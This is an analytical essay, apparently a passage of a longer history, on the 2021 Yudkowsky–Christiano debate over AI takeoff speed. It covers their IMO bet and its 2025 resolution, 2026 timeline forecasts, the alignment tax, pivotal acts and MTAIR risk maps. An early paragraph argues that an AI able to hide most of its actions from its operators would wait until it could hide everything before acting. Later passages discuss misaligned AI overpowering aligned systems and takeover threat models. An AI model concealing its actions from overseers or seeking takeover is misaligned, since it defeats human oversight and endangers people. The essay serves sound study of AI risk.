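At Richard Ngo's request, Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay on 14 September 2021, typing his reactions as he read. Christiano joined him online that evening. They published the commentary and the conversation together (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano's basic argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would come first, but not that it would have nearly as much effect. He pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An AI's circumstances can also change abruptly even when its abilities improve gradually, because an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to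 wait until it can hide everything before it acts.

They had a similar disagreement about self-improvement. Christiano expected AI that was mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that was great at it. Yudkowsky replied that it might come first by only a month, or an hour. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny change in how many new neutrons each one produces makes an enormous difference. After 10,000 generations, a thousand neutrons will almost certainly have died out if each produces an average of 0.999 new ones, but will have grown to about 22 million if the average is 1.001.

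Alexander found this comparison confusing in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his 2022 summary of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that neutrons disappear but an AI keeps its earlier improvements, so any AI that can reliably improve itself is already past the threshold. The question is then how quickly it improves, and he thought Yudkowsky needed more evidence for a sudden change in speed.

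Yudkowsky's favourite example was human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans are close relatives with similar brains, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a fairly small change could produce large gains in those abilities. He expected AI companies to pick up such gains as they became available, because they would be trying to make their systems useful all along. Yudkowsky thought the example still showed that some designs open up many new abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

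Both points seem right to me. Humans show that a large jump is possible, and Christiano's explanation gives a reason to expect smaller jumps when people are looking for them. Alexander wrote that Christiano had convinced him not to put too much weight on the example of humans, although he still thought people should prepare for either kind of takeoff. So the exchange persuaded at least one reader on a point that mattered to the argument.

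Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about economic growth partly because they disagreed about how much regulation would limit it. Yudkowsky thought regulators would keep AI from building houses or driving most cars, however capable it became, and he expected world output to stay on trend until an AI killed everyone. Christiano thought much of the early growth would come from less regulated activities, such as making computer chips, solar panels and robots. Someone could therefore agree with Christiano that AI would improve gradually and with Yudkowsky that this would barely raise output.

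### The search for a prediction

Christiano was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept describing people with Christiano's views as surprised by events such as the 2016 victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over a leading Go player. Christiano said that if Yudkowsky wanted credit for being less surprised, he should state in advance what he expected. Christiano wanted bets that would resolve by 2025.

He was willing to make forecasts himself. He expected AI in any given field to become steadily more useful until its output was comparable to that of humans, and then to take roughly a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact. He predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming a great deal before any catastrophe. He expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars, and thought it very likely that world output would grow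 by 10% in a single year before the end.

Yudkowsky found it much harder to name something that would support his view. He was more confident about what happens once AI is extremely powerful, and he thought the period before that could go in many ways. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He also allowed for smooth progress, so seeing it would be only weak evidence against him.

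The growth forecast came closest to a bet. Yudkowsky thought 10% growth would be hard to achieve, and agreed that if AI clearly caused such growth, the world would look more like Christiano's prediction. But he could win only if the world ended before that happened. Christiano later offered a version with a deadline, with a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky still couldn't win much before 2045 unless catastrophe was close.

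Christiano and Yudkowsky may have passed over a better candidate for a bet. When Christiano described a world with trillions of dollars of AI revenue and investment, Yudkowsky said it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. This was a real disagreement that could be tested without the world ending. But Yudkowsky hoped to find something that would happen sooner, and they moved on to what else their views ruled out.

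Near the end of the session, Christiano said his main update was a clearer understanding of what Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a model that made a lot of money, even if someone might do so with one that ended the world. This explained why they were having so much trouble, since Christiano had mainly used commercial value to measure whether an AI mattered.

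Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Yudkowsky resumed the discussion on 20 and 21 September. Cotra wasn't sure the two men disagreed about the technology as much as they thought. She recalled Yudkowsky saying that the step from subhuman to superhuman AI might take two hours or a couple of years. Yudkowsky could imagine anything in that range, while Christiano considered two years likely and ruled out two hours.

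Christiano then suggested considering how long a given AI, working alone, would need to turn itself into a superintelligence. He guessed that this time might halve each year. At that rate, it would take about 13 years to get from an AI that needs two years to one that needs two hours, although in practice the two-year AI would speed up progress. Either way, there would be a long period in which AI could improve itself, but only slowly. Yudkowsky expected a threshold below which an AI working alone would never become a superintelligence and above which it might do so very quickly.

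Cotra summarized the disagreement in terms of how long an AI would need to turn itself into a superintelligence. On Yudkowsky's view, that time drops from infinity to a small number, while on Christiano's it drops from infinity to a large number and then shrinks. Christiano replied that this was "probably the main important disagreement". Cotra's summary is about as good a statement of a crux as the exchange produced. But neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano thought GPT-3 could turn itself into a superintelligence however long it ran, so the systems of 2021 couldn't show who was right.

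Christiano also described the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible. In this scenario, AI's output doubles about once a year while humans drive the research. Then AI takes over the research, and the next doublings take six months, three months and so on. However many of these doublings there are, together they take less than a year. If earlier AI had little effect on the physical economy, this would be a fast takeoff by his definition, though much slower than the two-hour kind. He thought it fairly unlikely but at least coherent.

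The one clear update during these conversations concerned Go. Christiano first granted that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, had been about five years ahead of the nearest competition. After Yudkowsky questioned his units, he recalculated in Elo, the rating system used in chess. Go programs had previously gained about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. At the earlier rate, this was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for better hardware and flaws in the ratings, Christiano settled on about ten years, which he agreed was a lot bigger than five.

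He didn't change his takeoff forecast. He thought Go programs had been easy to improve because hardly anyone had invested in them, whereas companies would already be spending enormous sums on the technology that led to AGI. His crux was how often such jumps happen in fields with heavy investment, and the size of this one had little bearing on that. Changing his mind about AlphaZero therefore brought the two men no closer to agreement.

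### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a question on which they gave different probabilities, namely whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO is a competition for high-school students with six problems worth seven points each.

Christiano wrote up the terms in early 2022. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the competition would be able to win gold, under suitable time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano invited him to name a higher figure if he wanted more credit for winning, then emailed him and treated the forecast as exactly 16%. The stake was credibility, meaning how far each result should change an observer's trust in them.

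Suppose an observer starts out trusting the two men equally. Yudkowsky considered a gold twice as likely as Christiano did, so a gold should double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, from 1:1 to 2:1. This is one bit of evidence, and it raises the observer's confidence in him from 50% to 67%. Christiano gave a 92% chance that no AI would win gold and Yudkowsky gave 84%, so that outcome would shift the odds in Christiano's favour by a factor of only 1.095, or about 0.13 bits.

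| Result by 2025 | Christiano's probability | Yudkowsky's probability | Evidence | Observer's trust in the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | 1 bit for Yudkowsky | 67% |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 0.13 bits for Christiano | 52% |

The bet was never likely to provide much evidence about who was right. If Christiano's 8% probability of a gold medal was correct, there was a 92% chance of 0.13 bits of evidence in his favour and an 8% chance of one bit against him, for an average of 0.04 bits in his favour. If Yudkowsky's 16% was correct, the average was 0.05 bits in Yudkowsky's favour. An undecided observer would need odds of 19:1 to become 95% sure that either man was right, which would take more than four results as informative as a gold medal.

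The bet's outcome may be worth less than one bit of evidence. A commenter objected that neither man had spent much time on the question, and suggested that a gold should improve Yudkowsky's odds by only about 5%. Christiano largely agreed. He moved his claim that Yudkowsky should get twice his weight into a footnote, and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

The link between the Olympiad and takeoff was also weak. Yudkowsky considered sudden progress more likely, which would justify a somewhat higher probability of gold. But many people who expected a gradual takeoff also expected a gold medal. One commenter thought that most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy and that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to have the more unusual forecast.

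In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. OpenAI's model had the same time as the students, two sessions of four and a half hours, and no tools or internet access. Three former medallists marked its proofs, while the competition's own graders marked those of Google's model.

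Forum users settled the bet informally. One thought the results didn't quite meet its terms yet but came close to a win for Yudkowsky, and a prediction market on the question rose to 93%. Another user argued that the ability plainly existed by the end of 2025 and that this was enough. In later arguments about the two men's records, people treated the bet as a loss for Christiano.

Christiano had said in advance that if an AI won gold in some years but not others, without being able to solve the hardest problems, he would update towards Yudkowsky, but by less. The results fit that description. DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points in 2024, short of gold and with extra time, and neither of the 2025 models solved problem 6. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four years at under 4%, and said that this was closer to what he really felt confident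 about.

The 2025 problems also made gold easier to win. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. Chen gave the five problems that the models solved ratings between 5 and 25, and the sixth a 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had included five problems rated 25 or below. Earlier AI systems had solved harder problems than those five, so Epoch AI thought the golds showed better reliability and little else.

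This makes the result weaker evidence about how quickly mathematical ability was improving than "gold" might suggest, but it doesn't excuse Christiano's forecast. He had realised that four attempts gave AI a good chance of meeting an easy set of problems, and had raised his probability of gold substantially because of it. His 8% was supposed to include years like 2025.

### Who predicted better

The bet became part of a broader argument about whose view had held up. In 2025, someone who had worked at MIRI wrote that they had understood Yudkowsky to mean that AI would go from being almost useless at intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. They thought many of MIRI's other predictions from that period made sense only if one assumed this stronger claim. Someone else pointed out that language models had barely been able to reason until December 2024 and had won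 Olympiad gold by the following summer, which looked fairly fast. A third person objected that in 2008 Yudkowsky had discussed very rapid takeoff mainly as a possibility people had to prepare for, without committing himself to it.

Another participant reviewed the September 2021 conversation and judged that Christiano had done mildly better than Yudkowsky. Christiano had expected more revenue and investment before AGI and smoother improvement in coding, but had wrongly predicted that the chip maker Nvidia would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI. The participant counted the Olympiad bet in Yudkowsky's favor, and found the two hard to compare overall because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions.

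That assessment seems fair, but it doesn't settle how takeoff will go. The forecasts that people could check by 2025 were mostly about the years before takeoff, while Yudkowsky's more distinctive claims were about what happens once AI can do AI research by itself. One defender of his side admitted to being mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been so far, but was still willing to bet at 2:1 that the central predictions of Christiano's 2018 essay would turn out false, because AI was getting more capable much faster than it was producing economic value.

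The argument was still going in 2026. An essay on Yudkowsky's views described him as surrounded by people who had predicted the course of AI pretty precisely. One commenter replied that this was basically just Christiano, and that the gap between him and Yudkowsky wasn't huge. Another said that several people, including themselves, had endorsed Christiano's arguments at the time. The first commenter withdrew the "basically just" but maintained that nobody had been precise, and the essay's author reworded the sentence. The discussion changed how people described the record, but there was little sign that it changed anyone's view of takeoff.

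### Christiano's later estimates

Christiano had never ruled out a fast takeoff. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten in 2022 that Christiano gave it about a one-in-three chance. Alexander learned this by talking to him, and was surprised that the leading advocate of gradual takeoff was so unsure of it.

In June 2022, Christiano published a list of points on which he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky. He agreed that the step from AI having a large impact to AI transforming the world would more likely take years than decades, and might well take only months. He explained in the comments that this period would begin with something like AI raising world output by 10% or automating a significant fraction of knowledge work, and end with something like the economy doubling every year or two. This fits his earlier position, which gave fast takeoff a one-third chance. Several years would leave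 time for a slow takeoff, and a real chance of months is about what one would expect given that estimate.

He also gave a 15% chance of a singularity, a period of explosively fast technological progress, by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. A commenter who expected AI sooner told him that if he raised the first figure to 50%, he would probably expect a faster takeoff too. Companies need time to build factories and put AI to work before a four-year doubling can begin, so the sooner extremely powerful AI arrives, the less likely the doubling is to finish first.

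By 2026 his estimate had apparently fallen. The commenter who defended Yudkowsky's record that year wrote that they had spoken to Christiano a few days earlier, and that he now gave slow takeoff, by his own definition, only a 40% chance. If both reports are accurate, his odds went from 2:1 in favour to 3:2 against, a threefold change (about 1.6 bits), and he no longer considers his best-known forecast the likelier outcome. Both figures are second-hand and probably rounded, so the size of the change is uncertain. I would still count it as an update, since the two reports seem to use the same definition and fall on opposite sides of 50%.

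The commenter didn't say why he changed his mind. The Olympiad result is unlikely to be the main reason, since Christiano thought people should conclude little from it. The 2021 conversations may have had a delayed effect, but the commenter's estimate was still about two in three after they ended.

Faster progress in AI is a better explanation. In September 2021, Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's forecast of a slow takeoff would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said that if this meant something as extreme as AI enclosing the sun to collect its energy, some important assumptions behind his forecast would have failed, and he wouldn't trust the forecast much. By 2026, many forecasters expected extremely powerful AI within a few years, and AI still had no obvious effect on world output.

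The 2021 exchange is perhaps the best argument for writing down one's cruxes, at least on takeoff. It probably didn't cause Christiano's update, but five years before the update became known, it recorded one of the things his forecast depended on. Without that record, someone looking at the two probabilities might guess that Yudkowsky's arguments had gradually persuaded him.

Yudkowsky didn't give a probability for slow takeoff, so no such comparison is possible for him. In 2021 he said that events between 2015 and 2020 had gone further in his direction, and away from Hanson's, than he had expected, and he called this a case of being wrong. He too was reacting to developments in AI. After the September sessions he was willing to discuss a world in which AGI came from an already profitable and crowded industry, as Christiano expected, but he didn't accept it as the default and thought that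 everyone would die in that world too.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes regular updates that make it fairly easy to see why its members change their minds. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75% as more data came in.

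Their forecasts then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Eli Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, although they had better methods and felt somewhat more confident.

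The November change was much larger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November under a 4% chance.

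All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest reason for the change.

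Most of these forecasts are about when AI will reach a certain level, but they also suggest how long takeoff might last. If one AI replaces the best researchers in 2027 and a later one beats experts at nearly everything before 2028, the two are less than a year apart. In one simple model that Lifland and colleagues considered, AI reaches superintelligence in about a year if it can keep improving through better software alone. In 2021, Christiano had called a similar one-year scenario unlikely but coherent.

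It would also probably be a fast takeoff by his definition. If world output began growing by 19% a year in December 2026, it would not finish doubling until the end of 2030. A one-year doubling before then would make the takeoff fast, and that is plausible if AI overtakes human experts in 2027 or 2028. But construction, supply chains and regulation could hold back growth for several years after superhuman AI exists, in which case output might still double over four years before it doubled in one. Bureaucratic delays, which Yudkowsky cited against Christiano's forecast, could therefore make it true.

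These forecasts still describe a fairly slow takeoff by the older definition, though, because they spread the change over many months or a few years rather than hours or weeks. METR's estimate supports Christiano, who said that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great. AI was already speeding up AI research considerably while companies still needed human researchers. It is still unclear how long that stage will last, and Yudkowsky always allowed that there might be one.

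## Competitiveness: statements before and after compared

A long takeoff would give developers more time to make their systems safe, but not more motivation. Their motivation depends partly on competitiveness, a word that alignment researchers used to compare agents with collections of narrower systems and also aligned systems with unaligned ones. The two comparisons can have different results. Developers have no strong reason to build dangerous agents if agents easily outperform narrower systems but are also easy to align. They may still skimp on safety even if narrower systems outperform agents.

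### Agents and services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people can get what a general-purpose agent could do without building one. In his model, companies build AI services that each perform a limited task, such as translating a document. Developing AI is also a set of tasks, so companies gradually automate that too, until their services can build any other service someone asks for. Together the services can do anything, although none needs long-term goals. *Book Review* (2019), on the blog Slate Star Codex, pointed out that AI already worked roughly like this. Google Translate and AlphaGo were separate systems, and nobody had a reason to write one program that both translated and played Go.

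Drexler also thought services would be easier to control, because developers could test each component, limit the information it received and use independent services to check one another's output. If he was right, the safer design would also be the better product, and competition between companies would do much less harm.

Rohin Shah doubted that services would stay ahead. In January 2019 he summarised Drexler's report in a post also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, and added that with deep learning, systems trained on a whole task kept doing better than systems assembled from designed parts, first in computer vision and language processing and now apparently in robotics. He expected services to come first because they need less computing power, but thought a single agent would beat them at most tasks once someone could build one.

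Richard Ngo, who had discussed the idea with Drexler several times, was also sceptical in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with an agent. A commenter suggested that humans could go on running companies while AI advisers did most of the thinking, since checking the advice needn't slow anyone down much. Ngo replied that these humans would be more like boards of directors, with the AI effectively acting as chief executive.

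Drexler thought someone would probably build agents unless people actively prevented it, but he hoped that powerful services would by then be able to keep agents in check. In the discussion under Shah's post, Wei Dai asked why someone wouldn't use the services to build an agent as soon as they could, which would leave no time to prepare defences. Shah answered on Drexler's behalf that an agent would add little to what services could already do, but noted that he disagreed.

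Later that year, Shah and Ben Cottier drew a diagram that covers this dispute in its boxes on incentives and modularity. Language models have since provided some evidence for both sides. One model can translate, write software and explain a contract, which fits Shah's point about integration. But Drexler had allowed for services with very broad knowledge of the world, as long as their tasks stayed bounded, and a model that answers a question and stops still fits that description. The agents that companies now sell are harder to reconcile with Drexler's claim that demand for agents would be weak, though they mostly work on tasks that users set. Shah's view didn't change, since he had expected agents to win before he drew the diagram.

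In September 2021 Ngo raised the related possibility that an AI could become far better than humans at mathematics without having goals in the outside world. Eliezer Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that a fairly shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, by memorising huge numbers of patterns. But he saw little overlap between proving such a theorem and solving alignment. So by then he and Ngo were asking whether a narrow system could do the particular work that would save the world, rather than whether it could win customers.

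### How a cost gap decides the matter

Suppose a company worth $40 billion can build a powerful AI system for $10 billion. It thinks there is a 5% chance that an unaligned system will cause a disaster and bankrupt it, so its expected loss is $2 billion. An aligned system would remove that risk. If the company cares only about money, whether it pays for alignment depends on the price and on any penalty for skipping it.

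| Cost of the aligned system | Penalty for skipping alignment | Extra cost of alignment | Expected cost of skipping it | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11 billion | None | $1 billion | $2 billion | Aligned |
| $20 billion | None | $10 billion | $2 billion | Unaligned |
| $20 billion | 60% chance of a $15 billion fine | $10 billion | $11 billion | Aligned |
| $100 billion | 60% chance of a $15 billion fine | $90 billion | $11 billion | Unaligned |

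The company counts only its own losses, so its calculation would be the same for a $40 billion bankruptcy as for a disaster that killed everyone, though the disaster would be incomparably worse. A fine can make up for a moderate gap between the company's losses and society's, but not an enormous one. Delay has a similar effect, because a company nine months ahead of its rivals can spend six months on safety and keep its lead, but a company three months ahead can't.

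It may also not be enough for most companies to use the aligned method. If ten companies can each build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 95% chance of using the aligned method, the chance that all ten use it is about 60%. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 90%.

### Christiano's requirement and MIRI's doubts

In a 2019 talk, Paul Christiano called the extra cost of an aligned system the "alignment tax", and distinguished between getting developers to pay it and reducing it. His own research focused mainly on reducing it. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* describes competitiveness as one of the prosaic programme's aims.

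This requirement is demanding because a method that adds little expense for this year's systems must also add little for next year's. In May 2020 Evan Hubinger, by then at MIRI, reviewed eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. For each, he considered whether training would cost too much and whether the finished system would perform well enough. His verdicts were tentative and mixed, so not everyone at MIRI had dismissed the programme.

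MIRI's leaders were much more pessimistic. In 2018 Yudkowsky had criticised Christiano's main proposal, which was to combine many copies of a weak but trustworthy AI into a stronger one. He doubted that the stronger AI would still be trustworthy. MIRI had been looking since 2017 for a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align, and in December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this effort had largely failed. The disappointing results changed his view of MIRI's own research, but they gave him and Yudkowsky no reason to think better of Christiano's approach.

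Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that very little was impossible on his model of intelligence, so these statements should not be read as saying that competitive alignment is impossible. He imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple and robust methods, and said that anyone who had it could even build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. But he thought people would have to get certain dangerous steps right on the first try, without the textbook, before easier and deadlier technology spread.

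Soares made a similar point about time in *a note about differential technological development*. In his toy example, AGI is 26 years away and the scarce resource is serial time, meaning time for work that researchers have to do one step after another. A project that brings AGI two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes 900 years' worth of research that many people could have done in parallel. If alignment works roughly like this, hiring more researchers may do little to make it competitive by the time anyone needs it.

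### Pivotal acts and Shah's alternative

In his first conversation with Ngo, on 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky explained why he thought somebody would have to carry out a pivotal act. He expected that, at best, only a few groups would have AGI for three months to two years, and that they could choose not to make it dangerously powerful. After that, too many others would have it. Somebody would have to use an early AGI to stop them, because he knew of nothing people could do without AGI that would be enough.

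His stock example was to release self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the kind of chip that runs most advanced AI. He didn't propose doing this. He said he had in mind something easier to align, though also too extreme for mainstream politics, and that he used the GPU example to show how much power the task required.

Ngo suggested that AI could instead speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than designing nanomachines, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. Ngo called this a crux for him, and it bears directly on competitiveness. If early AI can do the research safely, it might reduce the extra resources alignment requires just when developers need that. If it can't, people have to find a way to reduce them mostly by themselves.

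Shah set out his plan in the MIRI question-and-answer session in March 2022. Researchers would find a way to align AI at a low cost relative to the cost of making it capable, everyone would use it, and regulation would deal with any holdouts. He expected Yudkowsky to reply that this plan was a pivotal act that relied on "magical low-cost alignment", which nobody would achieve before everyone died.

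Part of the dispute was therefore about the definition of "pivotal act". Shah had proposed one if the term covers anything that ends the period of danger, but not if it means a single drastic action by whoever controls an early AGI, since his plan relied on many developers adopting the same method. But Shah and Yudkowsky could have agreed on either definition and still disagreed about whether the cheap method would exist. Shah identified that as the crux, and added that people's willingness to use the method and regulate it well might be another.

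One reason Yudkowsky doubted plans like Shah's was that he thought optimists described AI too abstractly to notice when they were asking for incompatible things. In the log of his conversation with Shah, he said that they imagine their AI supplying complete instructions for building nanotechnology when they are asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when they are asked how safe it is.

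A user called Vaniver took up this argument in the question-and-answer session. He worried that people estimate the chance of each desirable property separately and then overestimate the chance of getting them all. Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so someone who treated these properties as independent would conclude that a quarter of numbers are both, though none are. Shah replied that the error can go the other way. Half of numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by four, so assuming independence would suggest that 12.5% are both, when the right answer is 25%. He also cited OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota. People had expected it to need special methods for long-term planning, teamwork and much else, but a fairly standard training method produced all these abilities.

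Shah's reply shows that the argument alone can't establish that safety and low cost conflict. That depends on how AI works, and there is some evidence that the two can be compatible. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, although GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger. Training the model to follow instructions had also made it a better product. Yudkowsky could accept this and still expect the same training to fail on much more powerful AI, so the result doesn't settle his disagreement with Shah.

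Even a competitive alignment method might not be enough. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes asked what would happen if almost everyone built aligned AI but a secret military laboratory built a misaligned one by accident. He thought Yudkowsky expected the misaligned AI to win, perhaps by using nanomachines that nobody could defend against. Shah agreed that this mattered, but the difficulty of alignment mattered more to him. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that attackers have the advantage because nobody can build a shield that withstands the strongest weapon.

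Another participant cited *Scaling Laws for Board Games*, which found that an AI with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of its games of Hex. The results resembled a contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computing power and the highest number wins. If real conflicts worked like that, aligned systems with nine times the rogue's computing power would win 90% of the time. If the alignment method halved their effective power, they would win 82%. War is probably not much like Hex, and a 10% chance of losing to the rogue would be terrible anyway. But the example shows why an alignment method has to sacrifice little performance as well as cost little money, even if nearly everyone is willing to pay for it.

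### Later positions and the turn to a halt

Christiano rejected pivotal acts in his June 2022 list of disagreements with Yudkowsky. He thought aligned AI could reduce the danger by doing alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and taking opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow, and that none of these had to be decisive by itself. Meanwhile, his Alignment Research Center was looking for a method that companies could adopt immediately and that would keep working as their systems improved, which restated the earlier competitiveness requirement.

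By October 2023 he was also supporting safety commitments by AI companies, and regulation to follow them. He wrote that a global, well-enforced pause would reduce the risk further if the world were united on it, but he didn't expect it to be. Commitments and regulation are ways to get developers to align their systems even when doing so makes them less competitive. His strategy had broadened, but there is no sign that he had changed his mind about the need to keep that disadvantage small.

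Shah's statements are also consistent. When AI Impacts interviewed him in August 2019, he guessed there was roughly a 90% chance that AI wouldn't cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those already worried about the long-term future. His estimate relied partly on AI researchers fixing safety problems as they arose, and he said historical case studies could change his mind about this. In 2022 he wanted regulation to deal with stragglers, which is compatible with expecting most researchers to behave sensibly.

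Shah also compared his earlier and later views fairly directly. Soares had asked the optimists for a concrete story in which things go well, and Shah linked to one he had written a couple of years before. He still endorsed the gist of its account of how organisations would behave and what they would use AI for, but thought its brief remarks on how AI works were out of date. Another participant objected that the story skipped the step where someone works out how to fix an AI that plans to kill everyone. Shah agreed that it didn't address this. His 2025 safety plan for Google DeepMind favours measures that developers can add to current training methods at short notice, so he was still looking for something developers would find practical.

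Yudkowsky and Soares changed their strategy much more. In September 2021, according to MIRI's index of the conversations, Yudkowsky predicted that governments wouldn't prepare for AI, coordinate over it or otherwise deal with it competently. In June 2022 he wrote that if all the powerful actors refrained from building AGI, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped everywhere. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide, indefinite ban on large AI training runs. MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and communications ahead of research, and in their 2025 book Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a treaty under which nobody could have more than eight of the most advanced chips without international monitoring.

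Such a treaty would restrict the same chips that the imaginary nanomachines melted, but governments could adopt it without first building an AGI. The proposal clearly departs from Yudkowsky's 2021 statement that he knew of no adequate act people could carry out by themselves. He may have become more hopeful about governments, or just decided that a treaty was the least hopeless option left. Neither his view on competitiveness nor Soares's changed. They called for a halt because they still expected no adequate method to arrive in time, whatever added expense or delay developers would accept.

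Their campaign therefore depends on the crux that Shah named in 2022. In a 2026 discussion of Yudkowsky's views, one critic argued that governments would be more likely to agree to a halt if technical experts supported it. Leading scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio already accepted that the risk was real, but the critic thought MIRI also had to convince experts that stopping indefinitely was better than trying hard to align AI. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that almost every concrete proposal for aligning a superintelligence had known catastrophic flaws, and that the evidence in Anthropic's safety reports was becoming less reassuring as its models improved.

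## Whether the 2021 conversations used the earlier maps

There is no sign that Ngo or Shah used the 2019 maps in their conversations with Yudkowsky in autumn 2021, although each had worked on one of them. Shah and Yudkowsky do not mention the diagram, Ngo's six arguments or Shlegeris's Stanford talk, even though Shah linked to other posts and papers when referring to ideas.

The page for *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* lists 34 forum posts and comments that link to the diagram. Twenty-two date from 2019 or 2020, and the last is from June 2024. None is a log of the 2021 conversations or a comment in the public discussion that followed. Someone could have mentioned the diagram without linking to it, but nobody seems to have relied on it.

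Some of the diagram's ideas came up in the 2021 conversations. When Soares asked Shah to describe MIRI's view, Shah said the main difficulty was target loading, the term Ngo had used in 2019 for getting an AI to try to do what its developers want. Target loading also has a box on the diagram, but Shah attributed the term to MIRI. He also mentioned a "broad basin of corrigibility", which is nearly the title of another box, but the phrase was older than the diagram. One would expect this overlap among people who had been reading each other's work for years, even if no one had drawn a map.

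### What became of the diagram

In October 2021, while the conversations were still going on, a reader tried to use the diagram as a rubric for analysing technology companies and soon found gaps. For instance, no arrow ran from AI services to correcting course through feedback, though better tools ought to make that easier. The reader started rebuilding the diagram in software that could handle probabilities. They then stopped to ask whether the diagram was still relevant to anyone's "live models or active plans" and whether there was a newer version, but nobody answered in the thread.

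The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) had begun publishing a newer version of the map on 16 August 2021, about three weeks before Ngo and Yudkowsky's first conversation. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, Cottier worked on it, and Shah gave feedback. The team added hypotheses, including some about the race to build advanced AI, and moved the map into modelling software so that it could eventually combine experts' answers to the individual questions into a probability of catastrophe.

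Numbers of this kind can help people find a crux. Suppose an optimist gives a 40% chance that advanced AI will have a bad goal, and a 25% chance that nobody will correct it in time if it does. The optimist's chance of catastrophe is then 10%. A pessimist who gives 90% to both gets 81%. The optimist's 10% would rise to about 23% with the pessimist's first figure alone, and to 36% with the second alone, so they should probably start by discussing whether people could correct a bad goal in time. Shah and Yudkowsky did not compare estimates like these in their log.

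The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, came out in June 2022, after the conversations and the public discussion had ended. It described a first version of the software that could take in probability estimates. Since then, the 2019 diagram has mostly been useful to other people who make such maps. The introduction to a thesis on automating MTAIR's work, *The Coordination Crisis in AI Governance*, reprints the diagram in a discussion of how technical researchers, policy specialists and strategists fail to understand one another.

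### The cruxes people named

The participants did look for cruxes in 2021, but they mostly did it on the spot. Shah suggested several within eight days.

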